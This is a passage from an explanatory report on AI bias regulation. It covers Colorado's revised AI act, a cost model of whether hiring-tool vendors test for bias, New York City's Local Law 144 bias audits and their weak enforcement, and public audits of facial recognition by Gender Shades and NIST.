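
| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
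| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after modifications | No |
| Yearly review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Legal protection for companies that comply | Yes | No |
| Notice that a company is using AI for the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Chance to correct data and ask for human review | Yes | Yes, with review only where commercially reasonable |

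Developers also no longer have to document for their customers how they evaluated a system for bias before deployment, a duty described in Vote Smart's *SB 24-205*. They must now describe the system's intended uses, its categories of training data and its known limitations. Because only known limitations must be disclosed, a vendor that tests the hiring tool and finds the ratio of 0.6 must tell employers about it, while a vendor that never tests may have nothing to report.

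Within 30 days, the employer must tell a rejected applicant why they were rejected, what part the tool played, and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer. That would help the applicant's lawyer, who otherwise might not know which vendor to sue. But the explanation covers only one decision, so it can't reveal a gap between groups.

The new act also divides responsibility between vendor and employer, so the vendor, which can remove bias from the tool, bears some of the cost. In a lawsuit under Colorado's discrimination laws, a court must allocate fault according to each company's share in the violation. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool as the vendor intended or advertised. The act voids contract clauses that would make the employer pay for the vendor's own discriminatory acts.

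Only the attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the company 60 days to correct it before he takes action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, assuming that his department needs one more employee working two-fifths of full time. That may be enough staff time to check whether companies post their notices.

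### Liability without a duty to test

SB 26-189 leaves Colorado close to the oldest of the four designs, in which the law forbids discrimination and each company decides whether to look for it. This can work when somebody else does the testing. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job advertisements, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October. Napolitano notes that both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into a gap between the numbers of men and women who saw the advertisements. Hiring tools are harder for outsiders to test, because an advertiser can observe who sees an advertisement but almost nobody outside an employer can observe whom its tool rejects.

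In the United States, the federal government has been withdrawing from the cases where such evidence matters most. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the commission's plan to rescind the Uniform Guidelines go further because they challenge the legal basis for these cases as well as their priority.

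Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII or state law. But the commission can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while an applicant usually has to sue first, based on a single rejection. Companies are now less likely to face federal enforcement over bias that a program learned from old data without anyone intending it. Companies operating in California still have to consider state law.

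### The developer's choice as a comparison of costs

A vendor that only wants to minimise its costs has to decide whether a test is worth the risk of a bad result. Suppose the hiring tool is ready but not yet on sale. Let *q* be the chance that it has an unlawful bias, *T* the cost of a test that would reveal this, *F* the cost of a repair and *L* the cost of losing a lawsuit. If the tool is biased, the vendor loses a lawsuit with probability *p*₀ if it never tested, and *p*₁ if it tested and sold the tool unchanged. The expected costs are:

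$$\text{no test}=q\,p_0L\qquad \text{test and repair}=T+qF\qquad \text{test and sell unchanged}=T+q\,p_1L$$

The probability *p*₁ is higher than *p*₀ because the test becomes evidence. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. An applicant who sues normally has to obtain thousands of records and pay an expert to calculate the selection rates. A test report provides the rates, the date the vendor learned of them and the names of the people who read them. If the vendor also recorded the less biased versions it tried, as a good certifier would require, the applicant can use one as an example of a less discriminatory alternative. A jury is unlikely to be sympathetic to a vendor that knew about a disparity and did nothing, even though knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it.

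The following figures are invented. A test costs $50,000, a repair $300,000 and a lost lawsuit $5 million. The chance of bias is 40%, *p*₀ is 5% and *p*₁ is 20%. The table shows the expected cost of each choice under different rules.

| Rule | No test | Test and repair | Test and sell unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $100,000 | $170,000 | $450,000 |
| Courts hold the lack of a test against the vendor, so *p*₀ rises to 12% | $240,000 | $170,000 | $450,000 |
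| The law requires a test, with an expected penalty of $200,000 for skipping it | $300,000 | $170,000 | $450,000 |
| Vendors that test must publish, and a bad result costs $1 million in sales and raises *p*₁ to 30% | $100,000 | $170,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Any vendor that tests gets legal protection, so *p*₁ falls to 2% | $100,000 | $170,000 | $90,000 |

If the vendor faces only liability, not testing is the cheapest choice until *p*₀ exceeds 8.5%, when testing and repairing becomes cheaper. Weaker federal enforcement makes not testing cheaper. If *p*₀ fell to 2%, it would cost only $40,000.

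In every row except the last, selling a biased tool unchanged after an honest test costs more than not testing. A vendor that doubts it can afford a repair therefore has good reason not to test. Publishing test results strengthens that reason if the requirement applies only to companies that test. It gives a vendor that has found bias a strong incentive to repair it before the results come out, but gives a reluctant vendor no incentive to test.

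The row for a compulsory test assumes an honest test. A vendor that assesses itself could choose a test that finds nothing. The test would cost $50,000 and the expected liability would be $100,000, for a total $20,000 lower than the cost of an honest test and repair. European hiring vendors will have this option. It is less attractive in California, where a court can consider the quality of the test. If the court treated a poor test like no test, the vendor would face the full $240,000 as well as the $50,000 for the test.

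Testing is riskier for a tool already in use, because the results also show what happened to past applicants. If a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over those applicants remains after the repair, testing and repairing the tool costs $370,000. Vendors therefore have the least reason to test tools that are already rejecting people.

The calculation leaves out the vendor's ethical concerns, its reputation and the losses of rejected applicants. It also assumes that the vendor pays when it loses a lawsuit. Rejected applicants often sue the employer instead, so the vendor may face much smaller costs than calculated unless its customers or the courts pass those costs on to it.

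### Legal privilege

Some companies try to lower *p*₁ by having a lawyer commission the test. Under US law, an opponent generally can't demand confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. If this protection, called privilege, covered the report completely, *p*₁ would fall back to about 5%. Selling the biased tool unchanged would then cost $150,000, less than repairing it. Privilege therefore reduces the legal risk of testing, but it also weakens the company's incentive to fix any bias the test finds.

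The privilege covers only what the company and its lawyers wrote to each other, not the underlying facts, so an applicant's expert can still calculate selection rates from the employer's records. A privileged report cannot serve as a public certificate, and a company that wants to show the test to a court as proof of its care will usually have to give up the privilege. In California, an employer that keeps its test secret may look to the court like one that never tested.

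### Safe harbours and the objection to them

A safe harbour is a legal rule that fully or partly protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Colorado's 2024 act had two. Under the first, a company that carried out the act's duties was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. Under the second, a company had a defence if it complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk and took specified measures to discover and correct violations.

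The table supports the argument for safe harbours. Companies will avoid honest tests if they expect the results to be used against them, and a promise of protection can change that. A safe harbour also gives a careful company some certainty about what the law expects. California's rule gives less certainty, because a company learns how much its test counts only after a judge or jury has considered it.

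The objection to safe harbours is that they can shield harmful systems. In the last row of the table, the vendor's cheapest choice is to test the tool, learn that it is biased and sell it anyway. If the tool then rejected a woman, she would probably lose her case because the vendor had paid for a report. The danger is greater if the protection depends on a management framework such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on bias. California's legislature dropped a safe harbour for certified developers from SB 813.

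Colorado's version was better than this suggests. The defence required companies to correct violations as well as discover them, and only the attorney general could enforce the act. But even a safe harbour that requires a repair may not attract many vendors on its own. If it reduced the chance of losing a lawsuit over past applicants from 10% to 2%, testing and repairing the tool already in use would cost $210,000, still more than the $100,000 for not testing. If courts also held the lack of a test against the vendor, not testing would cost $240,000, so the vendor would test.

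A better safe harbour would protect a company that publishes its results and corrects the bias within a fixed period, such as six months. It should reduce only fines and punitive damages, so that rejected applicants could still claim compensation for their losses. Vendors would prefer full immunity, but it would encourage them to test by denying applicants this compensation.

SB 26-189 has no safe harbour of this kind. Compliance with it is not a defence to a claim under any other law.

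### A registry, a tax and shared liability

The compulsory tests and public registry that Marin-Llobet and colleagues proposed in July 2026 would remove the option of not knowing. The proposal attaches four consequences to the results, each with a model in another industry:

- Like refrigerators, which must meet energy standards that the US government tightens over time, new models could be no more biased than a baseline that becomes stricter.
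- Regulators could bar highly biased models from high-stakes uses, as they limit who may receive a drug with serious side effects.
- Developers would pay a tax on bias, modelled on the US tax on cars that use too much fuel. It would rise with the degree of bias and with the model's sales or use.
- Developers would share liability with the companies that use their models, as a maker of mouldy drywall shares it with the builder. A developer that had failed to disclose the bias would bear more.

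Unlike a lawsuit, the tax would apply even if no injured person discovered the bias. Suppose the rate for hiring tools were 1% of sales for every 0.01 by which the impact ratio fell short of 0.8. At a ratio of 0.6, a vendor with yearly sales of $2 million would owe $400,000 a year, so a $300,000 repair that raised the ratio to 0.8 would save it money within a year. A tax also avoids the abrupt cutoff of a pass mark.

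But a tax needs a single agreed number, and the proposal specifies neither the measure nor the rate. A tax on a model's average result would miss biases that cancel out, while a tax on the worst result would depend heavily on which tests the registry included. A profitable developer could also pay the tax and change nothing. The rejected applicants would receive no money unless the law set some aside for them. One of the three researchers owns shares in Cangrade, a company that works on removing bias from machine-learning models. They state that Cangrade doesn't build language models and that they don't expect it to profit from the paper.

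Shared liability is the most practical of the four, and Colorado's new act already applies a version of it to lawsuits under state discrimination law. The extra liability for failing to disclose bias is harder to design well. A developer that has never tested its model has no results to disclose, so without the compulsory tests this rule would give it another reason not to test.

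## New York City's mandatory bias audits

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers have since collected the audits and interviewed the auditors, and the state has examined how the city enforces the law.

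### What an employer has to do

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, enforces the law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains most of the procedure. An employer that wants to use the hiring tool has six things to do:

1. *Check whether the law applies.* It covers software that uses statistics, machine learning or other AI and substantially helps to decide whom to hire or promote, including at the screening stage. The job must be at an office in the city, at least part time, or be a remote job attached to one. Software that only searches for people to invite falls outside the law, because those people have not applied.
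2. *Find an auditor.* The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors.
3. *Have the ratios calculated.* The auditor reports a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
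4. *Publish a summary.* It must give the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use.
5. *Tell applicants.* Those who live in the city must hear at least ten business days beforehand that a tool will assess them, and on what characteristics. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Employers don't have to offer a human assessment instead, unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant.
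6. *Repeat the audit every year.*

An employer that breaks the rules faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't define a violation, which could mean one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If it means one tool, a year without an audit costs at most $547,500. If it means one applicant, using the tool on 1,000 people in one day could cost $500,000 at the lowest rate.

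None of these duties depends on the audit's result, so Local Law 144 allows an employer to publish an impact ratio of 0.1 and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the page where the public can report an employer, lists only three grounds: no audit, no published summary and no notice.

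The law places no duties on the vendor, which could repair the tool. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. The law therefore relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, which should make employers ask vendors for fairer ones, but few people looking for work can be so selective.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

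About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law, because an employer without covered software has nothing to publish. But surveys suggest that AI hiring software is common, so many employers may not have complied.

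The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same hiring tool. The first counts the tool's score for 40% of the decision, and experience and a written test for 30% each, so the law requires an audit. The second counts all three equally and doesn't need one. Applicants can't tell which employer needs an audit, and the law provides no procedure for challenging an employer's decision that its software is exempt.

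Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Outsiders can see that an employer has published nothing, but not whether it was required to publish. The employer may not use a tool the law covers, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit, seen the results and decided to keep them private.

A lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish its audit results. Published ratios can help rejected applicants to sue, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish under a local law. A discrimination case can cost far more than $547,500 in penalties. Employers therefore have a financial reason not to publish, just as vendors have one not to test. The federal retreat from disparate impact has since removed only part of the legal risk.

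If employers keep bad results private, the published audits will make hiring software look better than it is. Nearly all the ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest employers' discretion as a possible reason.

Some employers stopped using the software instead, Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (September 2024). The city had not yet taken any enforcement action at that time. Applicants may not have benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires employers to publish their selection rates.

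### The auditors' own criticism

Some of the people paid to carry out the audits have criticised the law. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises the findings of Groves and colleagues, who interviewed audit providers and studied the public comments on the draft rules. Auditors had serious trouble getting the data they needed, which is unsurprising because the employer needs the audit but the vendor, which has no duties under the law, usually holds the model and its training data. They also worried that the rules left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose flattering data or comply in form only.

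Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of covered software and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits. The audits therefore omit some of the people hiring tools are most likely to harm. For example, a program that marks down employment gaps will probably hurt applicants who have been seriously ill, but the audits do not measure this effect.

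Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors, criticized the city's calculation in 2023. They argued for measures that take better account of employers' cut-off scores and are less sensitive to how scores are distributed. Because New York compares how often each group scores above the median, an employer that interviews only the hiring tool's top 200 applicants could publish a better ratio than the 0.60 among the people it actually selects.

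Auditors have a commercial reason to want more demanding audits, which would cost more. But they were describing defects in audits they already sold, which makes their criticism somewhat more credible.

### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no public collection of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had overwritten old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team had saved a copy, so they left it out. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

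Researchers found 116 audits in 44 reports, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published any audits. Three firms produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group with 20% each, and BABL AI with 16%.

With so few firms doing the audits, one auditor's habits can affect much of the public record. An impact ratio should never be above 1, because the law divides each group's rate by the highest one. But 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because DCI Consulting Group chose the comparison group differently. Some tables also gave a selection rate that did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. The city could have caught both problems with simple spreadsheet checks.

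Three quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and the researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of their source. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their results didn't measure how the tool treats people. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

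Historical data can also mislead, because employers may pool their records. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the other employers were filling different jobs. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 500 men and 500 women. Nine of them select 100 men and 95 women, and the tenth selects 100 men and 50 women. The pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is about 0.9, and the tenth employer may publish it although its own ratio is 0.5.

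Gerchick and colleagues found signs that some audits pooled applicant data from several employers without explanation. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington contained identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because they drew on the same analyses. A JetBlue applicant can't tell how many of the people in the company's audit applied to an airline.

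### How many tools look biased?

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. If 4% of all ratios are below 0.8 and an audit contains 20 of them, the chance that at least one is below, treating them as independent, is:

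$$1-0.96^{20}\approx 56\%$$

Some of the low ratios will have come from small groups, where chance has a large effect, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased.

Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each audit's results by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined. They found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these sets of results, but never in one that compared only men and women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool had favoured a group of white applicants over a group of non-white applicants by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest showed no clear trend. This suggests that a vendor who checks only for sex bias will miss most of what these audits flag.

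A good ratio is weak evidence too, partly because of how many applicants the auditors left out.

### What missing labels do to a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP forbids auditors to infer race or sex, so they exclude these applicants from the ratios and state how many there were. BABL AI's criteria, described earlier, do provide for inference.

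Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move a result. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants have no label. If all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate, *SR*, must lie in this range:

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\le SR\le\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower end assumes that the tool rejected all the unlabelled applicants, and the upper end that it selected them all. For example, if a group has 100 known applicants and the tool selected 40 of them, the audit reports a selection rate of 0.4. If the most selected group has a rate of 0.5, the impact ratio is 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But if 20 more applicants belong to the first group and have no label, its true rate could be as low as 40/120, or 0.33, and as high as 60/120, or 0.5. The true impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.67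 to 1, so a tool with a published ratio of 0.8 could clearly fail the rule or select both groups at the same rate.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had unknown demographics, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the same applicants can't all belong to every group at once. If the applicants with unknown demographics divide among the groups as the others do, the share falls to 28%. The researchers doubt that they divide this way, but nobody knows whether they do. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data means the ratio could take almost any value.

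An auditor could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the employer has a record of whether the tool selected each of the 20 people. Suppose it selected 8 and rejected 12. The group's rate is lowest if it includes only the 12 rejected people (40/112) and highest if it includes only the 8 selected ones (48/108), so the impact ratio lies between 0.71 and 0.89. New York does not require auditors to publish results for unlabelled applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require it.

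### Did the tools improve between 2023 and 2024?

Yearly audits should show whether a tool became less biased after its first test. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023, but a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of them. In the other 12 cases, some employers may have broken the yearly audit rule, stopped using the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it. Some new reports may also have been too hard to find.

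In almost all of the 13 pairs of audit reports, the company kept the same auditor and the same type of data from one year to the next. The reports don't show whether the tools improved. Some of the 2024 reports seem to have used records from the same period as the year before, so they could not have shown the effect of any repair made between the two audits. Others used newer records or a mixture of old and new.

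Even a clear rise in an impact ratio would be hard to interpret. If the ratio went from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have fixed the model, but different people might have applied, or another employer might have joined the pool. The reports lacked the version numbers that would help separate these explanations. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date of the tool's first use, which the law requires, and in 62% they could not find the job it was used for.

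Auditors could isolate changes in the tool by also running the new version on last year's applications, as a certifier can after an update.

Companies have drawn confident conclusions from single audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another tool showed every result in green, although all the results came from test data. BABL AI reported that software from the vendor Eightfold had "passed", although the auditor lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit with a failing verdict. Clients may have kept any failures private, and a pass under BABL AI's criteria seems to depend more on the developer's evidence and explanations than on the impact ratio, which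 a reader who sees only the word "passed" is unlikely to know.

### The state's audit of the city

On 2 December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs many of the bias audits and can expect more business if enforcement becomes stricter.

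DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found few problems; a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports only one. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the companies they examined, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. These violations are only potential, and one company may account for several, but the difference between the counts is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

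DCWP's choice of companies was a bigger weakness than the violations it missed. Researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the review could not have found employers that ignored the law entirely. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for other companies that the law might cover, and urged the city to do the same.

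DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two between July 2023 and June 2025, the period under review. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls were misdirected (9 out of 12, according to the vendor's blog post). One operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

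There might not have been many more complaints even if the telephone line had worked perfectly, because DCWP asks people in its guide to give the name and type of the tool, and an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. Complaints are therefore least likely against the employers that disclose the least to applicants.

DCWP had not asked for the job of enforcing the law. Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Mayuga described the agency's approach as "education-first" and mentioned the small number of complaints, though the Comptroller's test calls make that number less reassuring.

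DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt report. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had found. It said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it does so little to look for violations that this doesn't show employers are complying.

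Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much better without amending it.

### New leadership in 2026

Sam Levine, who became the agency's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has a reputation for enforcement and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April 2026, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. By November, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), Mamdani had given DCWP more money and staff, and the agency had a new Research and Analytics Division for data-heavy investigations.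 These additions address the shortage Mayuga described.

Hiring tools are not yet an obvious priority. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, but most of the initiatives it highlights concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, though they also cover algorithmic decisions. In February 2026 DCWP (2026) announced inspections and compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies. The campaign targeted agencies that prey on job seekers, which is more familiar work for a consumer agency than checking impact ratios.

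The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. For hiring audits, that means the original rules, which took effect on 5 July 2023 and are still the version shown on the city's official rule page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. In May, Hoodline reported on a proposal for a city AI watchdog. A separate body could bring the expertise that DCWP lacked, but it would need the power to demand employers' records to get beyond null compliance.

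### What better drafting could fix

Many of these failures come from how New York wrote its law, and another legislature could avoid them, but others would affect almost any bias audit. The table separates these two groups and adds a third, problems with the city's enforcement, which a determined commissioner can improve under the current rules.

| Problem | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
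| Employers decide whether the law covers them | This law | A yearly declaration of all hiring software |
| Audits are scattered, and new ones erase old ones | This law | A central register with permanent copies |
| The audit compares scores at the median | This law | Ratios at the cut-offs employers use |
| A bad result has no consequence | This law | A pass mark, or a duty to respond |
| Nobody looks for missing audits | Enforcement | Checks that don't wait for complaints |
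| Some applicants give no race or sex | Auditing in general | Ranges, and results for unlabelled applicants |
| Some groups are too small to test | Auditing in general | More data, or a clear statement that the test is inconclusive |
| The client chooses and pays the auditor | Auditing in general | Assignment by a public body, as in Gujarat |

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. The easiest ones deal with publication. Employers would submit each audit to the agency, post it at a standard web address and keep earlier audits online. A common machine-readable format would include the tool's version number, the date it was first used and the period the data cover. Researchers could then do in minutes the checks that took this team hundreds of hours.

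Their other recommendations would change the audits themselves. Auditors would cover more protected groups, explain how they pooled the data and report disparities across the whole range of scores. They would also get better access to the system, perhaps through a connection that lets them run any test without seeing the vendor's confidential model. Published guidelines would govern any overall verdict, so that "passed" meant the same thing in every report. Each report would name the people at the company who reviewed the results and explain how the company decides what to do about bias. That would be useful in New York, where a reader can't tell whether anyone with authority over the tool has looked at the ratios.

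The researchers admit that much of this would be hard to carry out, because experts still disagree about how to audit algorithms. They leave some of the hardest questions for later work, including how to license auditors and how to stop companies from choosing whichever auditor will give them a favourable result. They also warn that even a good audit of one tool can miss bias in the hiring process as a whole. If two tools and then a manager screen applicants in sequence, each with an impact ratio of 0.9, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

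Their last recommendation is that employers register an audit before they start using a tool, and that the agency visibly penalise those that don't. Registration alone would not end null compliance, because employers that consider their software exempt would not register it. A legislature could require every employer above a certain size to list all its hiring software each year and explain why it considers any of it exempt. An employer that filed nothing would then be breaking the law, and an inspector could compare the lists with vendors' customer records. Until somebody collects that information, nobody can tell whether the 116 audits cover most of the tools in use in New York or only a small selection with favourable results.

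## Public testing of facial recognition

New York's audits rarely show whether a tool improved, because the data change from year to year. Improvement is easier to measure in facial recognition. A researcher can test several companies' software on a set of photographs, publish each company's errors under its name, and repeat the test with the same photographs after the companies have had time to react. The results are the best available evidence on whether public embarrassment makes developers reduce bias.

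### Gender Shades and the retest

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that labels faces male or female. Existing collections of test photographs were poorly suited to measuring bias, since some were only 22.5% women and others only about 5% darker-skinned people. They therefore built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist judged the skin types. Women made up 44.6% of the benchmark and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

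Buolamwini and Gebru ran the test in May 2017 on products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. They then followed a practice from computer security, in which researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru published the study with a video and a website.

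For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Error for all faces, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
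| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 8.66% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 6.60% |

The three named companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. All three still made the most errors on that group, but the gap between Microsoft's best and worst groups had nearly disappeared. Overall error rates also fell, so the improvement did not require lower accuracy for other groups.

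### How much of the improvement came from publicity?

This case is the best argument for naming companies. All three companies released new versions within 190 days of the private warning, and IBM took only 66. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. Errors also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the study had highlighted. That alone proves little, because the products made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2017, so almost any improvement would have shown up mainly among darker-skinned women.

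In August 2018, software from Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but Amazon's mislabelled nearly a third of the darker-skinned women. Evidently, a company could eliminate its software's errors on one group while many remained on another.

But this was not a controlled experiment. It covered only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting facial recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to Gender Shades, which means the publicity had already reached it. Neither company has a result from 2017, so we can't tell how much either improved. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 49% that year, Amazon improved as much as IBM did without being named.

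Facial recognition was also improving generally. Slides by Grother, who works on the tests at the US standards agency NIST, describe "broad durable gains" in accuracy between 2017 and 2026. The named companies would probably have made some of their improvement anyway, though perhaps not within seven months.

The companies also knew how the test was designed. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the paper explained how to assemble a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, compared with the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Much of the difference arose because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. A company that knows the benchmark can also tune its software to official portraits without improving it on other photographs.

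Finally, the private warning and the public naming came too close together to separate their effects. IBM released its new version two weeks after the newspaper article, so its engineers had probably started work before the article appeared. They may have wanted to fix a fault they had just learned about, or to have a fix ready when the press reported it.

Publicity probably made these companies fix this fault sooner. The fault was narrow, however, because labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. One attempted remedy also did harm, because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

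### How NIST measures unequal errors

NIST tests recognition itself. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs that it does not release. For each pair of photographs, an algorithm calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of mistake:

$$\text{false match rate}=\frac{\text{pairs of different people declared a match}}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

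$$\text{false non-match rate}=\frac{\text{pairs of the same person declared no match}}{\text{all pairs of the same person}}$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Which mistake matters more depends on the use. A false non-match can lock a customer out of a bank account, while a false match can let a thief in or lead the police to the wrong person.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the agency compares groups. To measure false matches, NIST pairs good portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. This is a harder test than pairing an old man with a young woman, because the people resemble each other more. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 pairs match falsely overall, then calculates the rate separately for 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes). The main summary figure is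 the highest group rate divided by the lowest. For false non-matches, NIST compares ordinary photographs from airport immigration desks with good portraits and reports the rates by region of birth.

False non-matches and false matches have different causes. Poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong height for a tall or short traveller, produces false non-matches, which better photography can fix. False matches occur even in perfect photographs, for example when the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group, a problem only the developer can fix.

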